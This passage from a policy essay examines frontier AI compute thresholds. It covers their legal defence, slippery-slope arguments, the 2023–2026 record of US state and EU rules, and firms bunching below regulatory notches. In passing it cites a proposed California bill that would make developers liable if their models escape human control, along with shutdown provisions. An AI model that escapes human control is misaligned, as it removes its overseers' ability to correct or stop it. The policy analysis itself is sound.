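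The AI Act also provides for delegated acts on how to measure training compute, but the Commission has so far explained how it counts compute in guidelines. A provider whose model crosses 10^25 FLOP only if synthetic data counts might try a similar argument. It is unclear whether this would work, since the two laws are worded differently.

### Whether a court has ruled on a frontier AI threshold

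As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on where a frontier AI threshold is drawn. This is not very surprising. Under California's law, smaller developers face no fines for breaching their duties, and most larger ones had published safety frameworks before the law required it. New York's law has not yet taken effect, and the European Commission gained its enforcement powers only in August.

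The largest current lawsuit about frontier models does not ask a judge to review a regulatory threshold. Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) announced that four groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business on 12 November 2026 to stop them developing advanced systems that spread the means to make biological weapons and carry out cyberattacks. Scripps News's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze models, warning of 'catastrophic' risks* (2026) describes the aim as a freeze.

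That case does not challenge a threshold set by a legislature. But if the groups won, the judge would have to decide which systems the order covered, with no statute to supply the number. Judges dislike doing that, as the remark about picking 70 out of the air suggests. Training compute could still come up in such a case. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* suggests that courts might use it as evidence that a developer could have foreseen harm, even where no law contains a compute threshold.

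### What a drafter should put on the record

An American legislature could win an ordinary equal protection case with an empty file. It should still write its reasons down, because a company may persuade a court to treat the law as a restriction on speech, and because an agency that later takes over the number will need reasons of its own. A European legislature and any agency need the file from the start. It should contain:

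- The harm the rule addresses and the duty that crossing the line triggers. A judge who can't tell what the duty is can't tell whether it is excessive.
- The reason for choosing this measure over the alternatives. For compute, these are mostly the practical advantages of early estimates and outside checks. The record should also say that compute is a filter, if it is one.
- The evidence for a floor and a ceiling, with a plain statement that the number between them is a convention. The FCC's 30% limit shows the danger of claiming more precision than the evidence supports.
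- The other numbers that the drafters considered, and why they rejected them.
- The cases that the line gets wrong, such as distilled models and long inference, and why the drafters accepted those errors or how an official can correct them.
- The rules for counting, adopted through whatever procedure the law requires.
- For each item a company must publish, why the public or the regulator needs it, and why a confidential report would not do.
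- The date of the data, and the date on which somebody will look at it again.

The written record can be short. In the invented example used earlier, the agency's capacity to read reports set a floor of 10^24 operations, and one dangerous model set a ceiling of 3 × 10^26. The agency would record the model counts and the test result behind those two figures, then explain why it drew the line where it did between them. It might say that it chose 10^25 because developers already know the figure from European law, and because the line would stay below the danger point for two years even if the compute needed for a given ability fell threefold each year. It might add that it knows the line misses distilled models, has asked Congress for power to designate them individually, and will publish new counts in twelve months.

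## Answering the slippery-slope objection

Thoroughly documenting the reasons for a threshold protects it in court, but the next legislature can still change the number as soon as it has the votes. Better reasons for 10^26 will not reassure a developer who fears a ban at 10^24, or a campaigner who fears that exemptions will make the law ineffective, because both fears are about what other people will do later.

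### Two objections under one name

The philosopher Bernard Williams distinguished two slippery-slope arguments in *Which slopes are slippery?* (1995). In the "horrible result" argument, the objection is to what lies at the bottom of the slope. In the "arbitrary result" argument, the objection is that any stopping place is arbitrary because there is a slope at all. His example of the first is embryo research. The law lets scientists experiment for a limited time on spare embryos from fertility treatment, and opponents expect the limit to grow until scientists are experimenting on developed embryos.

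The arbitrary result argument is close to the paradox of the heap, and a defensible range answers it. A defensible range does not answer the horrible result argument, because a company can agree that 10^26 lies inside the range and still expect legislators to abandon that threshold.

Williams thought the slippery-slope argument depended on what people mean by a "natural progression" from one step to the next. They may mean that there is no reasonable place to stop, or that people will not in fact stop. So he asked separately whether a distinction is reasonable, meaning that someone can give a decent argument for it, and whether it is effective, meaning that people will stick to it. A line at 7.3 × 10^25 that testers derived from careful experiments might be reasonable but abandoned after one legislative session. The line at 10^26 has so far been effective but poorly reasoned.

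Some slippery-slope objections are really complaints about consistency. LaFollette (2005), in *Living on a Slippery Slope*, describes a consistency argument as one in which the reason for the first step already justifies the bad later step. For example, a critic might object that "the line had to go somewhere" would justify any number, and regulators can answer by giving a better reason for 10^26. Someone making a true slippery-slope argument accepts that there is a good reason to treat 10^26 and 10^24 differently, but predicts that legislators will ignore it.

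### What the objector has to show

Frederick Schauer wrote the standard modern article on slippery slopes in 1985. He defined the argument as a claim that a harmless first step, the "instant case", will lead to a feared later one, the "danger case", or make it likelier. *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, by the economists Rizzo and Whitman, quotes his definition and lists three components: an acceptable first decision, an unacceptable later one, and a process by which the first raises the chance of the second. Someone who says "first 10^26, then 10^24, then every university laboratory" has supplied the first two components but not the process.

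The size of the increase matters more than the chance of the bad outcome itself. A rational objector refuses the first step only if

harm of the later rule × (its chance after the first step − its chance without it) > benefit of the first step

Suppose, with invented figures, that a reporting law is worth $100 million and that a premature ban would cost $20 billion. If the law raises the chance of a ban from 5% to 6%, the added risk has an expected cost of $200 million, and the objector should oppose the law. If it raises the chance only to 5.2%, the expected cost is $40 million, and the law is worth having. The law can also lower the chance of a ban, since a modest law that works may remove the demand for a harsh one.

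LaFollette notes that people tend to use slippery-slope arguments when they lack evidence. Someone who opposes a 90-mile-an-hour speed limit doesn't need one, because they can cite the deaths that followed earlier increases. LaFollette also complains that objectors often treat a step that might lead somewhere bad as if it were bad in itself, when they should at least regret having to give it up.

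Two common replies to the objector are too quick, though. One is that legislators can refuse the later rule if it is bad. Rizzo and Whitman answer that the people who accept the first step are not the ones who will decide on the next. A state senator who votes for a reporting duty in 2025 cannot control how the senate votes in 2029. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) makes a similar reply to the fear that reporting rules lead to overreach. It concedes that regulatory creep is real, but says that any move to heavier rules will depend on human decision-makers acting on evidence. That should reassure a company that worries only about what the evidence will show, but not one that expects later legislators to act on habit or political advantage.

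The other quick reply is that a rule that looks bad now may look right by the time legislators adopt it. Rizzo and Whitman respond that the first step can itself change the circumstances, so that a bad rule comes to look sensible. But the reply is strong for compute thresholds, because the ability developers can get from a given amount of compute changes every year. President Biden's October 2023 executive order set its threshold at 10^26 operations. If the compute needed for a given ability has fallen threefold a year since then, a model trained with 10^25 operations in December 2026 matches one trained with about 3 × 10^26 at the time of the order. A threshold of 10^25 today would then be looser, in terms of ability, than Biden's was.

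The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* uses a slower estimate, in which efficiency doubles every 16 months. At that rate, 10^25 today corresponds to about 5 × 10^25 in 2023, half the original threshold. So whether a cut to 10^25 is a step down the slope or a correction depends on how fast efficiency improves, which researchers still dispute.

### How a first rule can make a second one likelier

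In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), the law professor Eugene Volokh explains how one policy can lead to another, an explanation that objectors usually omit. He lists six ways gun registration might lead to confiscation and finds only two fairly plausible. Both work by making confiscation easier to carry out, and neither requires anyone to change their mind about guns.

Volokh uses an example about street cameras to show how a first step can lower the cost of the next. In a city, 20% of voters want no cameras, 20% want cameras without face recognition, and 60% want cameras with it. But 30% of the people in the last two groups would vote no because of the price. A plan with face recognition from the start gets 70% of 60%, or 42% of the vote, and fails. Plain cameras get 70% of 80%, or 56%, and pass. Once the city has paid for the cameras, the objection to the price disappears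 and face recognition wins with 60%, so the people who wanted only plain cameras have helped bring about what they opposed.

In AI law, reporting duties play the role of the plain cameras. They give the state a list of who trains large models, an office that receives incident reports, staff who know how to read them, and a definition that companies' lawyers already understand. Without these, a state would find it very hard to enforce a cap on compute. Evidence of this mechanism would be a stricter bill that reuses what the earlier law set up, together with legislators who once called strict rules unworkable and now vote for them because those resources exist.

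Volokh stresses that this kind of slippery slope depends on an unusual pattern of preferences. If 30% of voters want no law, 40% want a moderate one and 30% want a harsh one, the moderates can join the harsh group to pass the moderate law, then join the no-law group to block the harsh one. The moderate law fails to hold when enough people like it least. For example, some people would prefer no law but think an unenforced law is the worst option, so once a law exists they vote to enforce it. California's smaller frontier developers have duties with no fines attached, which invites that reaction. The Reason Foundation warns that if companies' reports become routine filings, legislators may turn to "heavier tools".

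A regulated company's preferences may follow the same pattern. Before there is a law, a developer planning a training run of 1.01 × 10^26 operations would prefer not to have one. Once a law sets the threshold at 10^26, the developer may prefer a lower threshold that also covers a rival's run of 9.9 × 10^25.

The second mechanism is that laws change attitudes. People tend to assume that the reasons behind an existing law are probably sound, so they more readily accept other laws that rest on the same reasons. *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes*, part of the article's serialization on The Volokh Conspiracy, quotes the columnist Charles Krauthammer, who wanted a total gun ban. Krauthammer called the ban on assault weapons "purely symbolic" and valued it for getting the public used to regulation. Something like this has happened with the numbers in AI regulation. Three states copied 10^26 from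 a federal stopgap, and Anthropic defended the harm figures in its draft bill by pointing to California's law.

The lesson people take from a law depends on what they think it is for. If they see California's SB 53 as a transparency law, it gives them a reason to support more transparency but little reason to support limits on training. A drafter can therefore weaken this mechanism by stating the law's purpose narrowly. Researchers could test for the mechanism by polling people in states with and without a frontier law, before and after enactment, to see whether support for stricter measures grew faster where the law passed.

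Most people who raise the slippery-slope objection have in mind tolerance of small changes, where each step is too minor to fight over and the law ends up somewhere nobody would have accepted in one move. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Judicial-Judicial Small Change Tolerance Slippery Slopes and the Extension of Precedent* describes this happening in courts, where judges extend a rule with vague edges from one case to a slightly different one. A fixed number leaves judges no vague boundary to extend. They also won't order a state to regulate a covered company's nearly identical rival, because the lenient American test for equal treatment lets legislatures draw such distinctions.

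Legislators can still move the threshold in small steps, and scientific notation can make a large cut look small. Changing 10^26 to 10^25 alters one digit but lowers the threshold by 90%. Legislators can also keep the number and change what counts towards it, for example by adding the compute a model uses when it answers. Evidence of a slippery slope would be a series of little-noticed amendments that would have failed if put to a single open vote.

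The last main mechanism is a shift in political power. Volokh's example is that burdensome registration might discourage people from buying guns, leaving fewer gun owners to vote against confiscation. An AI law that requires audits creates firms that sell audits, and an agency with inspectors has a reason to ask for more of them. Lobbying records and witness lists would show whether the firms and the agency campaign for heavier rules.

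This mechanism probably increases duties more easily than it lowers the threshold, because extending the threshold to small developers also adds opponents. A few companies have reason to oppose a law at 10^26, while hundreds would have reason to oppose one at 10^24, including universities and start-ups with sympathetic stories.

### The slope towards a law that covers nobody

Schauer observed in his 1985 article that the other side can nearly always make a slippery-slope argument too. If one side warns of too few exemptions, the other can warn of too many, and each of Volokh's mechanisms works in both directions.

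Rizzo and Whitman describe a process that applies especially well to the loosening of rules. They take it from the philosopher David Hume, who contrasted kindness towards a particular person with general rules of justice. A judge wants to spare a sympathetic defendant but worries about appearing to ignore precedent. At first, only the most soft-hearted judges make exceptions. Each exception gives other judges a precedent to cite, so less soft-hearted judges begin to make exceptions too. Eventually, most judges think the rule has become too weak but keep weakening it.

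Many frontier AI developers could make a sympathetic case for exemption, such as a university consortium, an open-source project or a start-up with one large model. American frontier laws give no official the power to exempt them, so exemptions could spread only through legislation. In Europe, a provider can contest the presumption of systemic risk, and each successful challenge could help the next provider argue for the same treatment. The European Commission can limit this by explaining what was specific to each case it accepts.

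Attitudes can drift towards weaker rules too. Once a narrow law exists, a broad one looks extreme by comparison. The Reason Foundation praised California's SB 53 as a better first step than the "heavy-handed" bill before it. New York's legislature then cut back its own law to resemble California's.

A compute threshold also loosens without a vote as algorithms improve, because models can reach the same abilities with less compute. People who want the law to keep covering those abilities therefore have to win a vote to lower the threshold.

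### The record from 2023 to 2026

Two things can slide, the number and the duties that it triggers, and they have moved differently.

| Date | Event | The number | The duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Biden signs Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | Report plans, security and tests to the federal government |
| September 2024 | Governor Newsom vetoes SB 1047 | 10^26, with a cost test | Safety plans, shutdown ability and outside audits, none of which take effect |
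| January 2025 | Trump revokes the order | Federal line disappears | Federal duties disappear |
| September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 | 10^26 | Disclosure and incident reports, no audits |
| November 2025 | European Commission proposes to simplify its digital laws | 10^25 stays | Later start for high-risk systems, no delay for frontier models |
| March 2026 | New York amends the RAISE Act | 10^26 stays, coverage of distilled models goes | Lighter, close to California's |
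| July 2026 | Illinois enacts SB 315 | 10^26 | Yearly audits for the largest developers |
| December 2026 | California legislators introduce AB 1, SB 27 and SB 11 | AB 1 proposes 10^25 | Proposals for resident evaluators, compute limits and a moratorium |

SB 1047 was the most ambitious American AI bill of its time to pass a legislature. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million, and some versions that other developers had modified. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down completely, and hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that carried an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the state's attorney general could have sued them. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, objecting that it regulated models based on their size and cost instead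 of their actual risks.

Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which kept the numerical threshold but dropped most of the earlier bill's other provisions. According to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025), lawmakers also weakened SB 53, dropping safety and liability provisions, after the technology industry lobbied them. An earlier draft of SB 53 had included outside audits from 2030.

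New York also narrowed its rules. The legislature's 2025 version of the RAISE Act included smaller models that cost at least $5 million to build, to cover distilled ones, and would have barred the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The March 2026 amendments removed both provisions.

The European simplification package shows that a legislature can loosen a law without changing its threshold. The Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The 10^25 presumption stayed, and enforcement against providers of the largest models began on schedule in August 2026.

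Until spring 2026, a prediction that regulation would slide towards strictness would have been wrong on almost every count. The US federal government had repealed its threshold, two states had settled for less than they first proposed, and Europe was discussing delays. Regulation began to tighten that summer, when Illinois added the audits that California had dropped. By mid-September, California Governor Gavin Newsom had signed several bills on chatbots and independent audits, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026).

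Focal News' *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026) reports that California's new legislature opened on 7 December 2026 with more than a dozen AI bills, including one that would make developers criminally liable if their models escape human control. Newsom and the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, both support new rules.

The bill closest to existing law is AB 1, the ASSURE Act, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. It would revise SB 53, and Mowshowitz describes it as the same law with evaluators inside the companies, real enforcement and a threshold of 10^25. It would count AI that speeds up its own development as a catastrophic risk. Washenko (2026), in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, adds that the bill would apply to more companies and cover the development of models. The bill also has sections on emergency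 shutdown and a new state centre for AI preparedness.

Senator Josh Becker's SB 27 would limit compute and capabilities and set minimum spending on safety and security. Both SB 27 and SB 11, the moratorium bill, go beyond requiring disclosure. California's disclosure rules let a company do what it likes as long as it tells the state, whereas under SB 27 the state would make some of the decisions.

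None of this is law. White notes in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that the session starts in earnest on 4 January 2027. SB 1047 passed both houses but did not become law. No legislature or regulator has yet lowered a frontier compute threshold.

### Whether the first rules caused the later ones

Opponents who warned that SB 53 would lead to further regulation can now point to AB 1, which came 14 months later as an amendment to it. The timing alone is weak evidence that one led to the other. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Slippery Slope Arguments* reports that in 1993 a health official in Princeton, New Jersey, denied that a rule on cigarette machines would lead to a total ban on smoking in public places, and that the commission later adopted such a ban. But attitudes to smoking were also changing in towns that had never regulated cigarette machines, so the ban might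 have come without the rule.

The same comparison can be made for AI. The US federal government has had no frontier threshold since January 2025, yet members of Congress have introduced three bills that would let it block dangerous models. Europe's threshold is older and lower than any American state's and carries heavier duties, but it has not changed. If a first rule were the main cause of the next, Europe should have moved furthest toward stricter rules and Congress should hardly have moved. The comparison is rough, because federal lawmakers can learn from state laws and European institutions work differently, but it suggests a cause common to both places.

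SB 1047 is stronger evidence because California had no frontier law in August 2024, when its legislature voted for audits, a shutdown requirement and liability. The demand for strict rules therefore came before the state's first mild law. Mowshowitz says that AB 1 brings SB 53 closer to what it should have been, which suggests that some supporters saw the milder law as only part of what they wanted.

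Events probably explain why the demand revived when it did. Mowshowitz writes that a year earlier politicians would not have come close to discussing SB 27, and he would not have endorsed it. He now thinks AI systems that improve themselves could be less than a year away and that Californians cannot wait for Congress. During that year there were also incidents such as the one at Hugging Face, and Anthropic declared that it had met its own threshold for accelerating research. His account is weak evidence about 120 legislators, especially since he already favoured regulation, but he describes responding to news and does not cite precedent.

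SB 53 still made AB 1 easier to write, because AB 1 takes the earlier law's definitions and reporting system and tightens them, much as Volokh's mechanism of falling costs would predict. Some of the pressure also came from within the state government. Mowshowitz reports that the bills carry out recommendations from a report by Newsom's administration and in places go further. California's Department of Justice, which enforces SB 53, is a formal co-sponsor of both AB 1 and SB 27, though it co-sponsors only a handful of bills a year. This is an example of the mechanism of political power, because the agency is asking for more power over the companies it supervises.

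Volokh suggests a rule of thumb for people who fear a slope: oppose even small proposals from groups that also want large ones, unless the small proposal is clearly very good. The rule's warning would have been correct in this case. The advocacy group Encode backed SB 1047 and SB 53, and the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) lists Encode and the Secure AI Project as co-sponsors of AB 1. But following the rule in 2025 would not obviously have helped. If SB 53 had failed, the same groups could have returned after the events of 2026 with a bill modelled on SB 1047, and legislators would have had no milder law to amend.

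So the incidents and the speed of progress were probably the main causes of the new proposals, and SB 53 mainly shaped their form. Votes in 2027 will test this, especially those of legislators who rejected SB 1047, accepted SB 53 and now have to decide on AB 1. If they say the reporting system has shown that regulation is practical, the first rule helped to cause the second. If they cite incidents instead, and legislators in states without any frontier law adopt equally strict rules, SB 53 contributed much less.

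### Round numbers as stopping places

Even if the evidence doesn't favour any one point on a slope, people can still stop at a point that stands out. The economist Thomas Schelling asked people where they would go to meet a stranger in New York if they couldn't arrange it beforehand, and many chose Grand Central Station at noon. He called such choices focal points, and they work because each person expects the others to settle on them too. In a dispute over a threshold, a legislator who gives up a round number like 10^26 is visibly retreating and has to say where the retreat will end, whereas a move from 8.6 × 10^25 to 8.1 × 10^25 would attract little notice.

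Embryo research, the subject of Williams's example, has such a line. In 1990 Britain banned experiments on embryos more than 14 days old, and the limit lasted for more than three decades. Two facts favoured it. Two weeks is easy to remember, and at about that age the first trace of the body's axis appears and the embryo can no longer split into twins. *A 14-day limit for bioethics* reports that philosophers widely criticise the slope argument against such research for lacking evidence.

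The history of the 14-day limit on embryo research is less reassuring than it looks, because for most of the limit's existence no laboratory could keep an embryo alive for 14 days. In 2016 two teams reached 12 or 13 days and stopped. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research removed longer experiments from its list of banned work, and pressure to extend the limit has grown. Likewise, the 10^26-operation threshold held without trouble from October 2023 to early 2025, while no known model had crossed it, and the first serious proposal to move it came once it had begun to constrain developers.

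Another weakness of compute thresholds is that every power of ten is equally round, so none stands out the way Grand Central Station does for Schelling's travellers. A legislator who abandons 10^26 could move to 10^25, and then to 10^24. Using powers of ten may prevent gradual creep, but it also makes each change tenfold.

Some round numbers are better established than others, however. A threshold is harder to move when other governments use it, because moving it means falling out of step with them. Four laws and drafts in the United States use 10^26, which has helped to keep it in place. European law uses 10^25. No government has enacted 10^24 for general-purpose models, and its best-known supporters want it for a treaty that bans training. A move from 10^26 to 10^25 would therefore end at another established threshold, but a further move to 10^24 would not.

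Rizzo and Whitman warn that an arbitrary stopping rule can keep officials from sliding case by case but still fail when someone challenges the rule itself. In their example, a state refuses to execute murderers with an IQ of 70 or below. Courts can apply that cut-off without arguing over each defendant, but anyone can ask the legislature why it isn't 69, and its members may lose confidence because they know they have no good answer. A threshold is easier to defend when people can see a reason for it. For a compute threshold, that means publishing the evidence for the floor and the ceiling, so that anyone who proposes going below the floor has to dispute a fact, such as how many reports the agency can read.

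They also recommend rebuttable presumptions, which is how the European threshold works. Allowing exceptions for unusual cases reduces the pressure to change the threshold itself. They compare this to the age of majority, which stays at 18 partly because a court can emancipate an unusual 17-year-old. This approach suits a developer whose harmless model falls above the threshold, but sympathetic judges could let exceptions accumulate.

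The duties a law imposes offer better stopping places than its numerical threshold. A threshold could stop at any of endless points between 10^26 and 10^25, but telling the state about a model is plainly different from needing its permission to train one. A company that fears licensing would do better to defend that boundary than to use its influence on the exponent. Volokh argues that firm limits on what government may do can make modest regulation easier to pass, because people who fear where it might lead can then support it. A statute could say that nothing in it lets the state refuse or delay a model. A later legislature could delete that sentence, but it would have to do so in public and explain why.

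The Volokh Conspiracy's *Reacting to the Possibility of Slippage* suggests pairing a proposal with a concession, so that neither side clearly wins and gains momentum for the next fight. For example, a legislature that lowers its threshold to 10^25 might ask the newly covered developers only for a short report and repeal an older filing requirement whose reports go unread. This would be harder with SB 27, because its sponsors want to slow the leading companies down, and any concession large enough to satisfy those companies would defeat that purpose.

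## Handling the edges of the line and revising it

Developers can adjust to a threshold even if legislators never change it. Under the Illinois act, a company with more than $500 million in revenue that has never trained a frontier model can avoid a yearly audit by ending its next training run just short of 10^26 operations. Economists call a jump in burden like this a notch and expect companies to cluster just below it.

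### Why companies gather below a notch

A company at its most profitable size gives up very little by being slightly smaller, because the last bit of growth barely pays for itself. Crossing a notch brings the whole cost of the new duties at once. A developer whose ideal training run is a little above the line will therefore shrink it if

profit lost by shrinking the run < cost of the duties above the line

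Take the estimate by Heim and Koessler that a run of 10^26 operations costs about $70 million, and assume for illustration that a model trained with four times the compute earns twice the income. A developer whose ideal run is 1.37 × 10^26 operations then makes a profit of about $95.7 million at that size, and $93.7 million if it stops at 10^26. Duties costing $2 million wipe out the difference, so every developer with an ideal run between those two sizes does better by stopping at the line. On these assumptions, the largest run that a developer would shrink is

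line × (1 + √(cost of the duties ÷ cost of a run at the line))²

| Cost of the duties | Largest run a developer would shrink to a line at 10^26 | Largest run a developer would shrink to a line at 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | 1.11 × 10^26 | 1.37 × 10^25 |
| $2 million | 1.37 × 10^26 | 2.4 × 10^25 |
| $20 million | 2.4 × 10^26 | 7.2 × 10^25 |

A $2 million duty is under 3% of the cost of a run at 10^26, yet it leads developers to shrink runs that would have been up to 37% over the line. The same duty has a much larger effect at 10^25, where a run costs only $7 million. A legislature that lowers the line tenfold and wants the same proportional effect on developers' plans also has to cut the cost of the duties tenfold.

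In California, companies that the law already covers have less reason to keep a new model below the threshold. The state defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. One such model brings a company under the law, so by keeping its next model at 9.9 × 10^25 it avoids only the report on that model. Rich companies about to cross the threshold for the first time have the most to gain from staying below it. In Europe the heavier duties apply to each model, so developers face the same incentive with every training run.

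### French employers and the fiftieth worker

French labour law has a notch at 50 employees that economists have measured closely. A firm that reaches that size must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of its payroll, create a health and safety committee and send the government monthly details of its employment contracts. It also faces higher costs if it dismisses ten or more people together.

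*Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) used tax records for all French firms from 1995 to 2007, focusing on about 200,000 manufacturers. Firm sizes normally follow a power law, so on a graph with logarithmic scales the number of firms falls along a straight line as size rises. In France the line broke at 50 employees. There were more firms with 46 to 49 employees than the power law predicts and fewer with 50 to about 58, after which the straight line resumed at a lower level. The same graph for American firms has no bulge below 50.

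Garicano and colleagues estimated from the shape of the break that the duties cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on wages. Growing past the line became worthwhile at about 59 employees, where the duties cost roughly €14,000 a year, less than half of one worker's pay. That was enough to keep some firms from hiring a fiftieth worker. Of the firms with 49 employees, 12% had the same number the next year, compared with 4% of those with 47 and 2% of those with 52. Firms just below the line were also more productive than their size would predict, as one would expect if some were holding back.

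The study put the cost to the French economy at 3.4% of GDP, but more than half of that comes from wages that could not fall to absorb the burden, which has no counterpart in AI training. The way firms adjusted their size does carry over, but it is harder to measure than it first appears. The drop in the number of firms at 50 employees is less clear in a second set of official records, based on employers' declarations about individual workers, so part of the bulge just below 50 may come from how firms count staff for tax. Garicano and colleagues doubted that cheating explained much of it, since employers who lie risk heavy fines and prison. They also cited studies of similar thresholds in Italy, Portugal, Sri Lanka and India, which found slower growth just below the line but little effect on the overall spread of firm sizes. Overlapping rules, uneven enforcement or poor data might explain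 why the effect was small.

In their model, a cost that rises with firm size reduces the number of firms at every size above the line, as happened in France. A fixed cost produces a pile of firms just below the line and a gap just above it, but has little effect on the largest firms. Most frontier AI duties, such as writing a framework or paying for an audit, cost about the same for a run of 10^26 operations as for one of 10^27, so the pattern to look for in AI is a pile and a gap.

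### Whether AI developers do the same

No published study appears to have found AI developers clustering just below a compute threshold. This is weak evidence that they don't, because nobody outside the companies could detect it. The French study covered hundreds of thousands of firms, whereas Epoch AI's mid-2025 list had 33 models above 10^25 operations.

The estimates are also too rough to reveal a cluster of models just below the threshold. In a simulation, Garicano and colleagues increased the error in their measure of firm size until a typical firm was off by a factor of about 1.6, and the effect of the regulation almost vanished from the graph. Epoch AI's estimates from test scores are off by more than that on average. A dozen models could fall between 9 × 10^25 and 10^26 without forming a visible cluster in its data.

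A regulator could do better by collecting exact compute figures, but it would need them from both sides of the line. The American states receive reports only from developers above it. European law requires providers of smaller general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, which the Commission's AI Office can request, so Europe is better placed to check whether models cluster just below 10^25 FLOP.

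Dean Ball objected to compute thresholds on the grounds that developers want to use less compute anyway, which makes it hard to tell whether they are avoiding the threshold or just being efficient. Several comparisons would help distinguish the two.

- Better algorithms reduce the compute that developers need at every scale, and have no reason to produce a gap at a number in a statute. Engineers may like round numbers too, so an investigator should check whether runs also pile up below 10^24, where no general-purpose threshold applies.
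- If a legislature moves the line, a pile that the law caused should move with it.
- At 10^26 the duties are heavy for companies above $500 million in revenue and light for the rest. If only the richer companies stop short, the law is the likely reason.
- Developers plan their compute in advance. A run that the company budgeted at 1.4 × 10^26 and ended at 9.9 × 10^25, with no technical reason on file, is close to direct proof.

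Productivity is a less useful clue here than in the French case, because a model that performs better than its compute predicts could come from a developer limiting compute to stay below the threshold or from one with better algorithms.

A developer that trims a training run to stay below the threshold also gets a slightly weaker model, so some apparent avoidance is the threshold working as a deterrent. The public loses more when the developer then recovers the missing ability through distillation or long inference, which the threshold does not count. An investigator who finds a cluster of models just below the threshold should therefore test their capabilities.

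### Splitting the jump into smaller ones

Tiers of duty replace one large jump with several smaller ones. Europe has two compute lines. Under the lower one, described in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 operations and can generate language or turn text into images or video. Training a model with a billion parameters takes roughly that much compute. The guidelines are not binding, but they set out how the Commission will enforce the law.

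The Commission allows exceptions to this lower line of 10^23 operations in both directions. A model trained with 10^24 operations does not count as general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech, while an unusually versatile model counts even if it falls below the line. The number is little more than a rule of thumb, which suits a line that affects hundreds of small developers and mainly triggers paperwork.

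Each tier adds another threshold, and the duties at lower thresholds must be much lighter to avoid distorting cheaper runs. A regulator could lighten a duty by applying it to only some models. For example, it could audit every model above 10^26 operations and a randomly chosen tenth of those between 10^25 and 10^26. If an audit costs $2 million, a developer just above 10^25 faces an expected cost of $200,000. According to the earlier table, this leads developers to scale back runs by the same proportion as a certain audit does at 10^26. The scheme is close to the gradual rules that Adam Kolber prefers to all-or-nothing ones, and it needs no new kind of paperwork.

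A revenue test protects small developers at the compute threshold, because crossing 10^26 operations adds little burden for a company with revenue below $500 million. It also creates a second notch at $500 million. A developer already above 10^26 takes on the framework duties if it earns $501 million instead of $499 million. A company would not turn away large sales to avoid those duties, but it might delay signing a contract from December to January. Because California counts affiliates' revenue, a company can't avoid the line by splitting itself up.

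A threshold based on training cost allows more compute whenever chips get cheaper, even if legislators never vote to raise it. According to the Center for Data Innovation, an early version of New York's RAISE Act required both 10^26 operations and at least $100 million in compute costs. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, so the cost test would already have been the stricter of the two. If computing prices halve, the same amount buys 2.9 × 10^26. New York dropped the cost test in March 2026.

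### Correcting individual cases

The European rules also let officials correct a misplaced model without moving the line, and the correction works in both directions.

A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that its model's training compute exceeds, or will exceed, 10^25 operations. The Commission expects providers to estimate the total before a large training run begins and to keep checking it for as long as they work on the model. The notification gives the figure and explains how the provider estimated it. The provider may attach arguments that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk.

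A provider's most direct argument against the presumption is that its model is not among the most advanced. The provider must supply evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark scores, that is strong enough to call the presumption "manifestly" into question. The Commission also considers how far the model is above the threshold. It will not accept the argument that safeguards make a capable model safe, because in its view the risk remains and the duties exist to require those safeguards.

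The duties apply while the Commission decides, so even a provider that wins must comply until then. Before ruling against a provider, the Commission lets it see a draft decision and respond. A provider that wins must notify again if the facts change.

This procedure lowers the notch only for developers well behind the frontier, but it will help more of them every year. When the negotiators chose 10^25, a model slightly above that figure was close to the best in the world. The largest run known in July 2026 used about 50 times as much compute. A provider at 1.2 × 10^25 can now plausibly argue that its model is not among the most advanced, so the effective European threshold has probably risen even though the number has not changed. The drawback is uncertainty, because, as Technology's Legal Edge observes, the Commission has broad leeway in deciding what counts as one of the most advanced models.

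The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do this on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) lists the number of users, scalability and access to tools among the criteria. The duties begin when the Commission informs the provider. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, and again every six months, but only with detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision.

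The Commission can also designate a model if its provider fails to report that training compute crossed 10^25 FLOP. The duties then apply from the date of the crossing, and the provider may face a fine.

Designation is the most important of these devices for a company thinking of stopping at 9.9 × 10^24, because a capable model just below the line is an obvious candidate for it. The power makes regulation somewhat less predictable for developers at every level of compute. A provider with a modest model and few users is unlikely to be designated, but one that distilled its model from a leading system can't be sure it won't be.

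### Counting changes made after training

A developer can also stay below a threshold by building on an existing model, so a law has to say whose compute counts. In Europe, that depends on who builds on the model.

If a provider keeps training its own model, before or after release, the Commission treats the result as the same model and adds up the compute. A model released at 9 × 10^24 operations can therefore cross the line a year later through further training.

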